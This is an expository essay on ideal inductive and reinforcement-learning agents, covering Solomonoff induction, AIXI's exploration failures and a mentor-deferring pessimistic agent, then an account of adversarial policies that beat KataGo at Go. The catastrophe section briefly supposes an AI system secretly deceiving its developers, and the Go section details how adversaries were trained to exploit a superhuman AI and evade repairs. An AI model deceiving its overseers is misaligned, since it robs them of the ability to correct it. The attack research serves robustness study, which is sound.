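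Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, weakens that requirement by allowing incomplete hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis can specify that every second bit is 0 and leave the others open. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the learner chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. In the example, the learner would bet confidently on every second bit and refuse any bet on the others that could lose money. The hypothesis would still be true if those other bits came from a halting oracle or from someone who reads the learner's forecasts.

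In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how much reward an infra-Bayesian learner loses while it finds out which of its incomplete laws holds. Their results cover repeated decisions in which nature may choose any distribution that the true law allows. A reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue had asked whether an infra-Bayesian version of AIXI could handle worlds with halting oracles. It could represent such a world and use the world's regular parts, but this would not teach it to predict the oracle's answers. Planning for the worst case also doesn't assign probabilities to events that the hypothesis leaves open.

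Wyeth and Hutter suggested in 2026 that the missing probability in Levin's version may represent a similar kind of ignorance. Sterkenburg lists their work among several attempts to interpret this probability, but regards the probability mainly as a formal device that makes the mathematics work.

### How universal is it?

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff essentially solved the problem of formalising optimal induction. His method keeps every theory that fits the observations, as Epicurus advised, and gives more weight to simpler ones, following the principle credited to William of Ockham. They compare its role in induction to that of set theory in mathematics, where one system of axioms can express nearly everything mathematicians do. They accept that nobody can run the method exactly, but see it as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate.

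Their claim is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no method beats any other on average if all patterns are equally likely. Over all strings of n bits, the probabilities ξ(x) sum to at most 1, so at most one string in 2^20, about a million, can have a probability at least 2^20 times as high as a fair coin would give it. Those are the only strings on which the predictor beats blind guessing by 20 bits or more, and the same limit applies to every other predictor. Solomonoff's method succeeds if our world produces one of the rare sequences with a short description. That is a reasonable bet, given how well science has done with short laws, but this evidence comes from experience, so Hume's problem remains.

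Sterkenburg argues that the method is not universal in any sense that would help someone choose a real method. One objection is that a law's weight depends on the programming language. A translator program can convert any program from one language to another, so the lengths of a law's shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. Solomonoff's supporters take this limit as a sign of objectivity, but with a 500-bit translator, a law's weight can still change by a factor of up to 2^500. The choice of language matters here in the same way that the choice between "green" and "grue" did for Goodman, because in a suitable language the law with the exception is shorter.

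A theorem in *The Wrong Razor* (2026) sharpens this objection. For a finite list of hypotheses, any prior that gives each one a nonzero probability is within a factor of two of a prior based on description length in some code. Such a code gives a hypothesis with probability p a code word of log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up, so a hypothesis with probability 0.3 gets 2 bits and a weight of 0.25. The advice to prefer short descriptions therefore rules out hardly any prior until someone has chosen the language. The paper also applies this criticism to AIXI and its embedded successors.

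Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the method's success. The proof of the loss bound uses only the fact that every law has a positive weight. Short laws have larger weights and therefore smaller loss bounds, but only because the language happens to make them short.

Treating Solomonoff's predictor as a gold standard gives little guidance either, because any computable method counts as an approximation to it under some choice of programming language and limit on computation. Every computable approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to ask what their method assumes and which data suit it.

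He applies this to a 2025 finding by Chris Mingard and colleagues that a neural network with randomly chosen parameters tends to compute simple functions, as measured by a common compression algorithm. They suggested a connection with Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg agrees that the finding may help explain why trained networks do well on new data, but only because this bias suits many real data sets, and researchers still have to show that it does for each kind of data.

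These criticisms seem right about real methods but are weaker against a perfect learner, which can run the mixture and will learn any computable law that its observations reveal. That learner still needs a language to fix its prior, though, and in the example with the reversed bits, the prior alone determined what it expected of the change.

### The probability of something that has never happened

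In 2026, writers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much this matters. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, the essay that started the dispute, defines a probability as canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of an asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits make estimates converge. The essay argues that the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI is not canonical, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation and Solomonoff's prior.

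One commenter replied by imagining a planet that has never suffered a large impact. Its inhabitants know physics and geology well, and they see an object the size of the Moon heading towards them. The commenter argued that they could surely estimate the chance of extinction. In the commenter's view, the world likewise offers abundant evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, and an ideal reasoner could simulate, atom by atom, a million civilisations building superintelligence.

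The essayist accepted the example of the planet because its inhabitants already know the mechanism from other observations. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. If a theory that predicts disaster and a theory that predicts safety fit everything seen so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Unlimited computation would then only let the reasoner calculate its prior more precisely, and the commenter had confused unlimited computation with data that could distinguish the two theories.

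The mathematics in this reply is sound. The essay also derives how much two reasoners can disagree if they use different languages. Evidence changes the odds between two fully specified laws by the same factor for both reasoners, so their initial disagreement remains. If translating programs takes at most 10 bits in each direction, their odds can differ by a factor of up to 2^20. One reasoner could consider the first law a thousand times more probable than the second, while the other considers it a thousand times less probable.

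But it is a strong assumption that both theories fit everything equally well. If each day's news is 1% more probable under one theory than the other, the likelihood ratio after a thousand days is about 21,000. Quiet years can also be evidence. A theory that gives a 2% chance of disaster every year gives fifty quiet years a probability of only 36%, so those years favor a theory that predicted safety. Quiet years don't count against a theory under which disaster becomes possible only after AI systems pass some level of ability, as long as the systems haven't reached that level. The essay's argument is strongest against the hope of testing theories like that.

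The simulation argument is also stronger than the essayist allows. People who disagree about AI mostly accept the same physics. "Disaster through deceptive machines" and "safety through good institutions" are competing guesses about what that physics implies, given how the world is now. Much of the disagreement may come from consequences that nobody has calculated. A perfect learner has unlimited computation, so it would have calculated them and would not share that uncertainty.

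However, a simulation needs starting conditions as well as laws. The reasoner doesn't know the position of every atom, the contents of every computer, or what everyone intends, so it would have to simulate all the starting conditions that fit its evidence and weight them by its prior. The weighting hardly matters for a thrown die, which will land on each face in about a sixth of the simulations under almost any reasonable assumptions about the speed of the hand. But if the outcome depends on one hidden fact, such as whether a particular system is already deceiving its developers, the answer is only as accurate as the probability the reasoner assigns to that fact. If 30% of the weighted simulations end in disaster, someone has to examine the system to move that figure towards 0 or 100%, because more computation won't.

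The essayist also argues that the same news can move people in opposite directions. If an AI system finds a large number of security flaws in software, some people will conclude that its abilities are growing beyond human control, and others that the warning will lead to regulation in time. The essayist infers that opinions may diverge permanently. But if two reasoners both give every computable law some weight, then by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins each must be certain that their predictions will eventually converge. Permanent disagreement requires at least one reasoner to give zero probability to something the other considers possible, as a footnote to the essay partly acknowledges. However, the theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes, so agreement about a catastrophe that can happen only once may come too late.

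The other argument is that some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no finite simulation can confirm that a loss is permanent, because a recovery might come after the simulation ends. This is a good objection to that definition, but it doesn't apply to "no human being is alive in 2100", which a simulation could settle by running until 2100.

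The essay's remedy is to look for precursors. People who disagree about a catastrophe can try to agree beforehand on an observable event that must precede it, and on whether that event should raise or lower their estimates. For example, a new virus must achieve sustained transmission between people before it can cause a pandemic. Epidemiologists can count how often new viruses reach that stage and test rival theories against the count without waiting for a pandemic.

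## An agent whose own choices decide what it observes

Acting can produce evidence that waiting never would. A farmer who wonders whether a fertiliser works can spread some and see what grows, while epidemiologists have to wait for a new virus to appear before they can count it. But acting also has drawbacks, and an agent that weighs them using its own beliefs may never take the action that would correct those beliefs.

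### Watching and setting

Suppose half the farmers in a district use a certain fertiliser. Of these, 80% get a good harvest, compared with 20% of the others. Perhaps the fertiliser works. Or perhaps it does nothing, and the farmers with good soil are richer, so they all buy it and nobody else does. Let X = 1 if a farm uses the fertiliser and Y = 1 if it gets a good harvest. Both explanations give every possible record of X and Y the same probability, so watching more harvests never changes a perfect learner's odds between them.

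The explanations differ about an intervention, in which someone sets X instead of watching the value it takes. Suppose an experimenter picks farms at random and fertilises them. If the fertiliser works, 80% will have good harvests. If soil is the cause, half of these farms have good soil and half have poor soil, so the figure is

$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$$

Forty farms are enough to tell whether the fertiliser or the soil explains good harvests. If 32 of them have good harvests, the odds shift by a factor of about 2,200 towards the fertiliser. If only 20 do, the odds shift by a factor of about 7,500 towards the soil.

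The learner's records already include plenty of fertilised farms and good harvests. Only the way farms get fertiliser is new. An experiment isn't always necessary. If the records had included soil quality, and a few farmers on poor soil had bought the fertiliser, the learner could have compared them with their neighbours.

### What an adaptable agent must know

Suppose an official gives the fertiliser to a random share p of the farms and bans it on the rest. An insurer can bet on each harvest, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a good harvest is above 65%. If the fertiliser works, that chance is 0.2 + 0.6p, so an insurer that always decides correctly starts betting when p passes 75%. If soil is the cause, the chance is 50% for any p, and the insurer never bets. Anyone who watches these decisions as p varies can tell which explanation is true.

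Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They consider every change that sets a variable to a fixed value or alters it by a rule that uses only its own value, such as adding 3, as well as random mixtures of these changes. If an agent decides optimally after all of them, an observer can use the points at which its decisions switch to reconstruct which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the expected reward the agent loses. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any such change.

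The theorem requires that the variables include all common causes, that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves, and that the agent know or be able to infer which change has occurred. It excludes a few finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects only the variability of an outcome and the agent cares only about its average. Most importantly here, the agent's decision must not affect the environment. An insurer who bets on the harvest meets this condition, but a farmer doesn't, because the farmer's choice of what to spread changes the harvest.

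It also concerns what the agent knows, not how the agent learned it. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar combination of cures and side effects. She can't try random treatments on them, so she must already know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. She may have learned this from her own experiments, other people's experiments or a textbook. She generally couldn't have learned it from a record of which features occur together, because several causal models usually fit such a record equally well.

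### Free tests and expensive ones

I. J. Good, who published the formula for unseen species, also proved a theorem in 1967 about whether to look before deciding. If an observation e is free, an agent that makes it first and then picks its best action a expects to do at least as well as one that picks immediately:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid e]\ \ge\ \max_a\sum_e P(e)\,E[U(a)\mid e]$$

Here U is the value of the result. On the left, the agent can choose a different action for each observation. On the right, it has to choose one action for all of them, which it could also do on the left. The two sides differ only if some possible observation would change the agent's choice.

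Suppose a landowner has ten fields of unknown soil. A good harvest is worth 100 and fertilising a field costs 20. If the fertiliser works, it raises the chance of a good harvest by 60 percentage points, for a net gain of 40 per field. If it doesn't, she loses 20 per field. She considers the two possibilities equally likely, so she expects to gain 10 per field by fertilising. If she could first learn whether the fertiliser works, she would use it only if it did, gaining 40 per field half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 20. That knowledge is therefore worth 10 per field, or 100 in total.

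A trial that costs 300 would not be worth buying for her, even if it were certain to settle the question, but it would be well worth buying for someone with a thousand fields. Free tests never hurt on average, but that doesn't mean a test is worth its price. Good's theorem also assumes that observing doesn't change which results are available. That is reasonable for reading a thermometer, but not for driving over a bridge to find out whether it will hold.

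The landowner calculates the value of the test from her own probabilities. If she were 99% sure that the fertiliser works, the test would be worth only 0.2 per field, and if she were certain, it would be worth nothing. Likewise, an agent that gives the truth zero probability will expect no benefit from the one test that could correct it. It loses nothing by running the test if it is free, but it has no reason to pay for it.

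### Self-confirming beliefs

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise has been consistent with their belief.

In their model, an agent assigns probabilities to different causal models of the world. In each period she chooses an intervention and observes some of what follows. She values an intervention by its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of her later choices, including any improvement that the new information makes possible. If an intervention is the best one given her beliefs, and its actual results don't change those beliefs, she is in a steady state and repeats it forever.

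A day with the ritual and a sunrise is worth 9 to the tribe, and a day with neither is worth 0. These figures are consistent with a sunrise worth 10 and a ritual that reduces the day's value by 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tribe values a lifetime of rituals at 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. It believes that if it skipped one morning, it would get 0 that day and 0.9 × 90 = 81 from the days after, and so lose 9. Skipping would actually reveal that the ritual is unnecessary, and life without it is worth 100.

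In their other main example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects fewer snakes, but people start breeding them for the money, and many escape. He had expected a payoff of −1, compared with −2 for doing nothing, and he gets −5. He had given this outcome zero probability, so he can't use Bayes' rule to update his beliefs. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each agent a set of fallback beliefs, one for each kind of evidence it thinks impossible, though the agent doesn't hold them consciously. The governor falls back on the true model and withdraws the bounty. Like the tribe, he didn't intend to test his beliefs, but the policy he preferred happened to be the informative one.

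Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent always reaches a steady state if nothing in the world is random and the truth is among the models she could fall back on, because each change of belief eliminates at least one model. The steady state may still be a mistaken one, like the tribe's. If the world is random, she may never settle. Suppose she is certain that one of two levers pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. Both really pay out 50% of the time. Whenever she uses one lever for long enough, its results fit the 50% lever better, so she switches to the other, where the same thing happens. Each win and loss together multiply the odds that the current lever is the 50% one by 4/3. No single result is impossible under her beliefs, so she never turns to her fallback beliefs. A model check like the one for the coin would expose the error, since neither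 lever has paid out 75% of the time.

Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent who knows that she may be missing something. She can't describe it, but she gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of producing a result that she could not have foreseen, and she gives such a discovery an overall value v*. The value of an action is then

$$\xi(a)\,v^*+\bigl(1-\xi(a)\bigr)\times(\text{its value if nothing unforeseen happens})$$

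Suppose the tribe correctly guesses that v* = 100. It will skip a morning only if 100ξ + 81(1 − ξ) is more than 90, so it must think the chance of a surprise is above 47%. If the ritual reduced the reward by 9 instead of 1, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. Halpern and colleagues point out that the unknown becomes attractive only when the known options are poor. The formula doesn't determine ξ or v*, and the agent has no better way to choose them than the doctor had to choose the likelihood for her catch-all.

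### An ideal agent that stops exploring

Unlike the tribe, which had ruled out the truth, AIXI rules out no computable environment. AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, built on the universal mixture, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can still repeat the same mistake forever.

They start with any fixed policy π that a program can carry out, however foolish. Then they construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The new prior is

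$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 that any departure leads to permanent ruin. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the most the agent can expect from a departure is 1/101, or about 0.0099. It will therefore stick to π as long as π promises more than 0.01. For example, it could follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, when it could do better by tossing a coin.

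This prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, so AIXI, like Solomonoff's predictor, has a complete list of hypotheses. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it learns nothing about what would follow the actions it never takes. For a predictor that only observes, changing the programming language increases the loss by at most a fixed number of bits, but Leike and Hutter show that no such limit holds for AIXI.

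They accept that this "dogmatic" prior comes from an unnatural programming language. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The obvious test doesn't clearly exclude theirs, because when ε is 0.01, their language can run any ordinary program with only about 7 extra bits.

The underlying problem doesn't require such a strange prior, either. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which a safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button gives 0 at first, but may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown time. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the switch never happening and spreads the rest over possible switching times, with earlier ones more probable. Its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second button at the start, then returning to the safe one if it gives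 0, is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

If the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability for "never" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the button starts paying at step 1,000, it will never find out. Yet it has reasoned perfectly, and the truth was on its list. It gave up because the answer was not worth the price, as the landowner with ten fields might. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general result, that maximising expected reward doesn't produce enough exploration to guarantee eventual optimal behaviour, whichever positive prior the agent has.

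Designers can add exploration deliberately. Laurent Orseau and colleagues designed a knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses the actions it expects to change its beliefs the most. If it started with even odds between fertiliser and soil, it would expect to learn nothing from watching another harvest and about 0.07 bits from each farm it fertilised, so it would experiment. Two other designs, BayesExp and Inq, pursue reward but sometimes explore in this way. They explore less and less often because there is only a finite amount for them to learn. In Thompson sampling, another method, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. Meulemans and colleagues mention this method as a remedy for AIXI's lack of exploration.

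### Hot stoves and traps

How much exploration is enough? Suppose a stove has burned a woman's hand a hundred times. Her record is equally probable whether the stove always burns people or burns them 10,000 times and then turns whatever they touch to gold. To refute the second hypothesis, she would have to burn herself another 9,900 times, and after that the number could still be a million. If it were half of all the touches she could manage in her life, she would have to spend half her life being burned to test it.

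Most people would stop long before that, because they think the gold is too unlikely to be worth the pain. Someone who insisted on a guarantee of optimal behaviour in every possible world could never stop.

Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its situation at the time. Suppose such an agent tries some course of action only n times, despite endless opportunities. Another computable environment is identical to the real one until the next try, and then gives the maximum reward forever. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with this environment too, so it would also stop after n tries there and never collect the reward. That would make it suboptimal in a computable environment, which contradicts the definition. The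 agent must therefore try every computable course of action again and again, in every recognisable situation that keeps coming back.

Some of those actions may be fatal. An agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries if each has at least a 1% chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose every means of destroying itself. They call an agent that has lost those means "incapacitated", because a person or an autopilot in that position would have lost most of its normal abilities. The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could reasonably stop exploring.

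The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with what is possible from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a pit and can't climb out counts as optimal. One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. With traps, even a perfect learner can't guarantee a good result. Suppose one of two identical-looking doors leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to none. No policy does well both when the left door is the good one and when the right door is. Calculation and past experience help only if they bear on these doors, and the agent can test a door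 only by going through it, which may trap it.

### Letting a mentor explore

Someone else may already know which actions are safe. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an ideal agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, which could be a person or a program with a good safety record.

The agent keeps a list of possible worlds and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable worlds, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, for example 95%. It finds the policy with the best worst-case reward over those worlds. It also picks a possible world and a possible description of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to its current probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get there. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's reward exceeds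 the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of its asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before. Imagine a twin of the real world that is the same until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until then, no observation can distinguish the twin from the real world, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If β is high enough to include the twin among the worlds that the agent considers, then causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either does something else or defers. If w is the twin's prior probability,

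$$P(\text{the agent never causes }E\text{ for the first time})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

With w = 0.0005 and β = 0.999995, the probability is at least 99%. The mentor may still cause E, so the result protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor wouldn't cause one. But the mentor doesn't have to recognise danger in somebody else's plans. If an autopilot proposed a bizarre manoeuvre, a pilot might not see that it would be fatal, even if the pilot would never fly it.

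The twin is the same device as Leike and Hutter's environment ν. Both punish a departure from what has happened so far, and no amount of ordinary experience is evidence against either. The device that traps AIXI in a foolish habit also keeps the pessimistic agent out of trouble. The pessimistic agent can't tell harmful novelties from beneficial ones, so with a high enough β it will probably avoid causing a particular beneficial one too. But it can do more than copy the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads always gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

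The guarantee is an unusual kind of protection against unknown unknowns because it doesn't require anyone to describe E. But a designer who can't describe E can't calculate w either, and so can't tell whether a given β is high enough. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which should raise the probability of both the real world and its twin. The guarantee also requires that the agent's lists include the real world and the mentor's true policy, and that the event be simple enough for the agent's world-models to detect. The full calculation is far too large for any real computer.

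### Actions and states that are not on the list

An agent that tries every action it knows about can still miss others. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a barley farmer with years of experience whose crop comes out deformed, although he chose what he thought were the best seeds and fertiliser. A neighbour tells him that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The farmer had never heard of either. He could have kept planting barley for years without discovering fungicide, because he didn't know he could use it.

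Innes and colleagues' learning program starts without some of the relevant variables and actions. It learns from its own trials and from an expert, who can mention variables or actions missing from its model. The program then adds them and revises its account of what causes what. In simulations on randomly generated problems, it converged on the best policy even when its initial model lacked factors critical to success. However, Innes and colleagues assumed that the expert is sincere and knows the whole problem, and that each decision is separate from the next. The program can get new evidence from the expert without running any dangerous experiment itself.

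Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent that has no expert and adds a state to its list when it arrives there. Their example is a spacecraft that knows part of its home planet and then leaves it. The agent can't choose sensibly in a new state without an estimate of the state's value, so it starts with the average for the states it already knows and improves the estimate by trial and error. Such an agent could use reverse Bayesianism to keep its old odds, but not to work out how valuable the new state is.

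Zhu and colleagues prove that the total reward lost while learning grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. This result depends heavily on three assumptions. The number of states is finite, and the agent returns to its starting point after every episode, so no mistake can trap it permanently. The third assumption, the "homeland condition", is that undiscovered states are very probably no more valuable than the average known one. Without this condition, the agent's starting estimate for an excellent new state could be too low, and the agent might neglect that state. The agent cannot establish the condition from any record of the states it already knows.

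Zhu and colleagues describe their bound as comparable to the best ones for agents that know every state from the start. It grows comparably with the number of episodes, but it has an extra term. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the extra term is about 16 times as large as the main one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

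## Go: the rules are fully known and a strong program still loses

The rules of Go already allow for every position and move a player can meet. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and when a group has no empty point next to it, the opponent removes it from the board. Under Chinese rules, no move may recreate an earlier whole-board position, two passes in a row end the game, and players score one point for each of their stones left on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround.

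The rules of Go determine which sequences of moves are possible and exactly how each move changes the board. They leave open only which moves the opponent will choose.

### Working back from the end

A player with unlimited computation could work out how good every position is without predicting the opponent. The method is backward induction. The player starts with finished games, whose scores follow from the rules. One move earlier, whoever has the turn picks the option that leads to the best score for their own side, and that fixes the value of the earlier position. The player repeats this step until it reaches the empty board. If V(h) is Black's winning margin after the sequence of moves h, with best play by both sides from then on, and ha is the same sequence followed by move a,

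$$V(h)=\begin{cases}\text{Black's score}-\text{White's score} & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_a V(ha) & \text{if it is Black's turn}\\ \min_a V(ha) & \text{if it is White's turn}\end{cases}$$

The calculation must end, because there are finitely many boards and no move may recreate an earlier one. V depends on the whole sequence of boards so far, because the earlier boards determine which moves are legal now. This makes the calculation laborious even for tiny boards. A 2×2 board has only 57 legal positions but 386,356,909,593 possible games.

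In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) computed exact values for many small boards. Their program saves work by proving one claim at a time. To prove that Black wins, it needs only one good move for Black at each turn, but it must answer every legal reply by White. On the 5×5 board, where Black can win all 25 points, the proof took 16 minutes on six processor threads.

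Their result for the 4×7 board corrected a published one. An earlier program, MIGOS, had found that Black captures everything and wins by 28, but it used a simplified repetition rule. Under the full rule, Black wins by only 12. Kharma and Schintke replayed the published best line and worked backwards from its end. After Black's 25th move, White loses by 28 with the published reply, but another reply limits Black's win to 3. White would choose the better reply, so Black must have made a mistake earlier in the line. Anyone who had assumed that 28 was also right under the full rule would have been confidently wrong, and calculation alone was enough to reveal the error.

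Solving the full board is far out of reach. Each of its 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361, or about 1.74 × 10^172, arrangements. According to MathWorld, an arrangement is legal if every group has an empty point next to it, and John Tromp determined the exact number of legal positions in 2016. The number is about 2.08 × 10^170, and the ChessProgramming.org entry *John Tromp* lists it in full. A proof can skip most positions, but Kharma and Schintke found that the work grows about tenfold with every two or three points added to the board. They estimate that solving 6×6 would take at least 50 days on one of their machines. If that growth continued to 361 points, which is a crude assumption, solving the full board would take more than 10^120 steps.

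There are limits in principle to how much a cleverer method could help. According to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Robson proved in 1983 that Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete, so with any method, the worst-case time to solve a position grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) classifies a version with Chinese rules as complete for exponential space, which makes it at least as hard. Neither result rules out a shortcut for the 19×19 board, but nobody has found one.

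### How KataGo learns

Strong programs use learned judgement instead. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source program that learns only from games against itself. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move in a position and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, adding about one position per "visit" and using the network to decide where to look. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the results of the search and its winning estimates closer to the results of the games.

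With 250 legal moves at each turn, ten million visits would not cover every continuation even three moves ahead. The program searches further only along lines that the network rates highly, so a wrong rating can also misdirect the search.

Skipping moves that look pointless is risky even in exact solving. On a board with one row of twelve points, Black can win by 2, but Kharma and Schintke's program couldn't prove this while it skipped moves that fill a player's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. In the proof it eventually found, Black fills an eye and White captures three stones on the next move. The sacrifice changes which boards can recur later, and Black needs it to win.

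Self-play also determines which positions the network learns about. If the network wrongly treats some kind of group as safe, both sides make the same mistake, so neither might try to capture such a group, and the game can end as the network predicted. Its estimate of who will win is then accurate for games against itself, even though a different opponent could have won. Testing it on held-out self-play games would not reveal the error.

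### An attack by encirclement

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's network started with random settings and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version to play or allowed KataGo more search.

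The first adversary beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. They trained a new adversary against this version, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

One adversarial program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically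 stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before it lost the ring.

The adversary isn't good at Go in general and loses to amateurs, but people can copy its trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the trick to beat several more programs.

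### Repairs that stopped only the old attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where an encirclement was already under way. The old adversary soon lost all 50 of its games against a newer network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different encirclement.

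Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. While training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

The other repair changed the type of network. Most Go programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so a ring across much of the board seemed a likely weak point. Tseng and colleagues used self-play alone to train a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

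The table shows how new attackers did against each repair. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Encirclement | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Encirclement | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Encirclement | 4,096 | 65% |
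| KataGo, December 2023 | Encirclement | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Encirclement | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Encirclement, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Encirclement, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Encirclement, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Encirclement | 65,536 | 78% |

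In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from capturing back. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

The repairs did make attacks harder. The separate adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits reached only 4% before its progress levelled off. But KataGo learned to handle only particular encirclements. The new attacks differ from the old ones mostly in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this work, suggested that the new attacks delay the collapse until it is too many moves ahead for the network to foresee.

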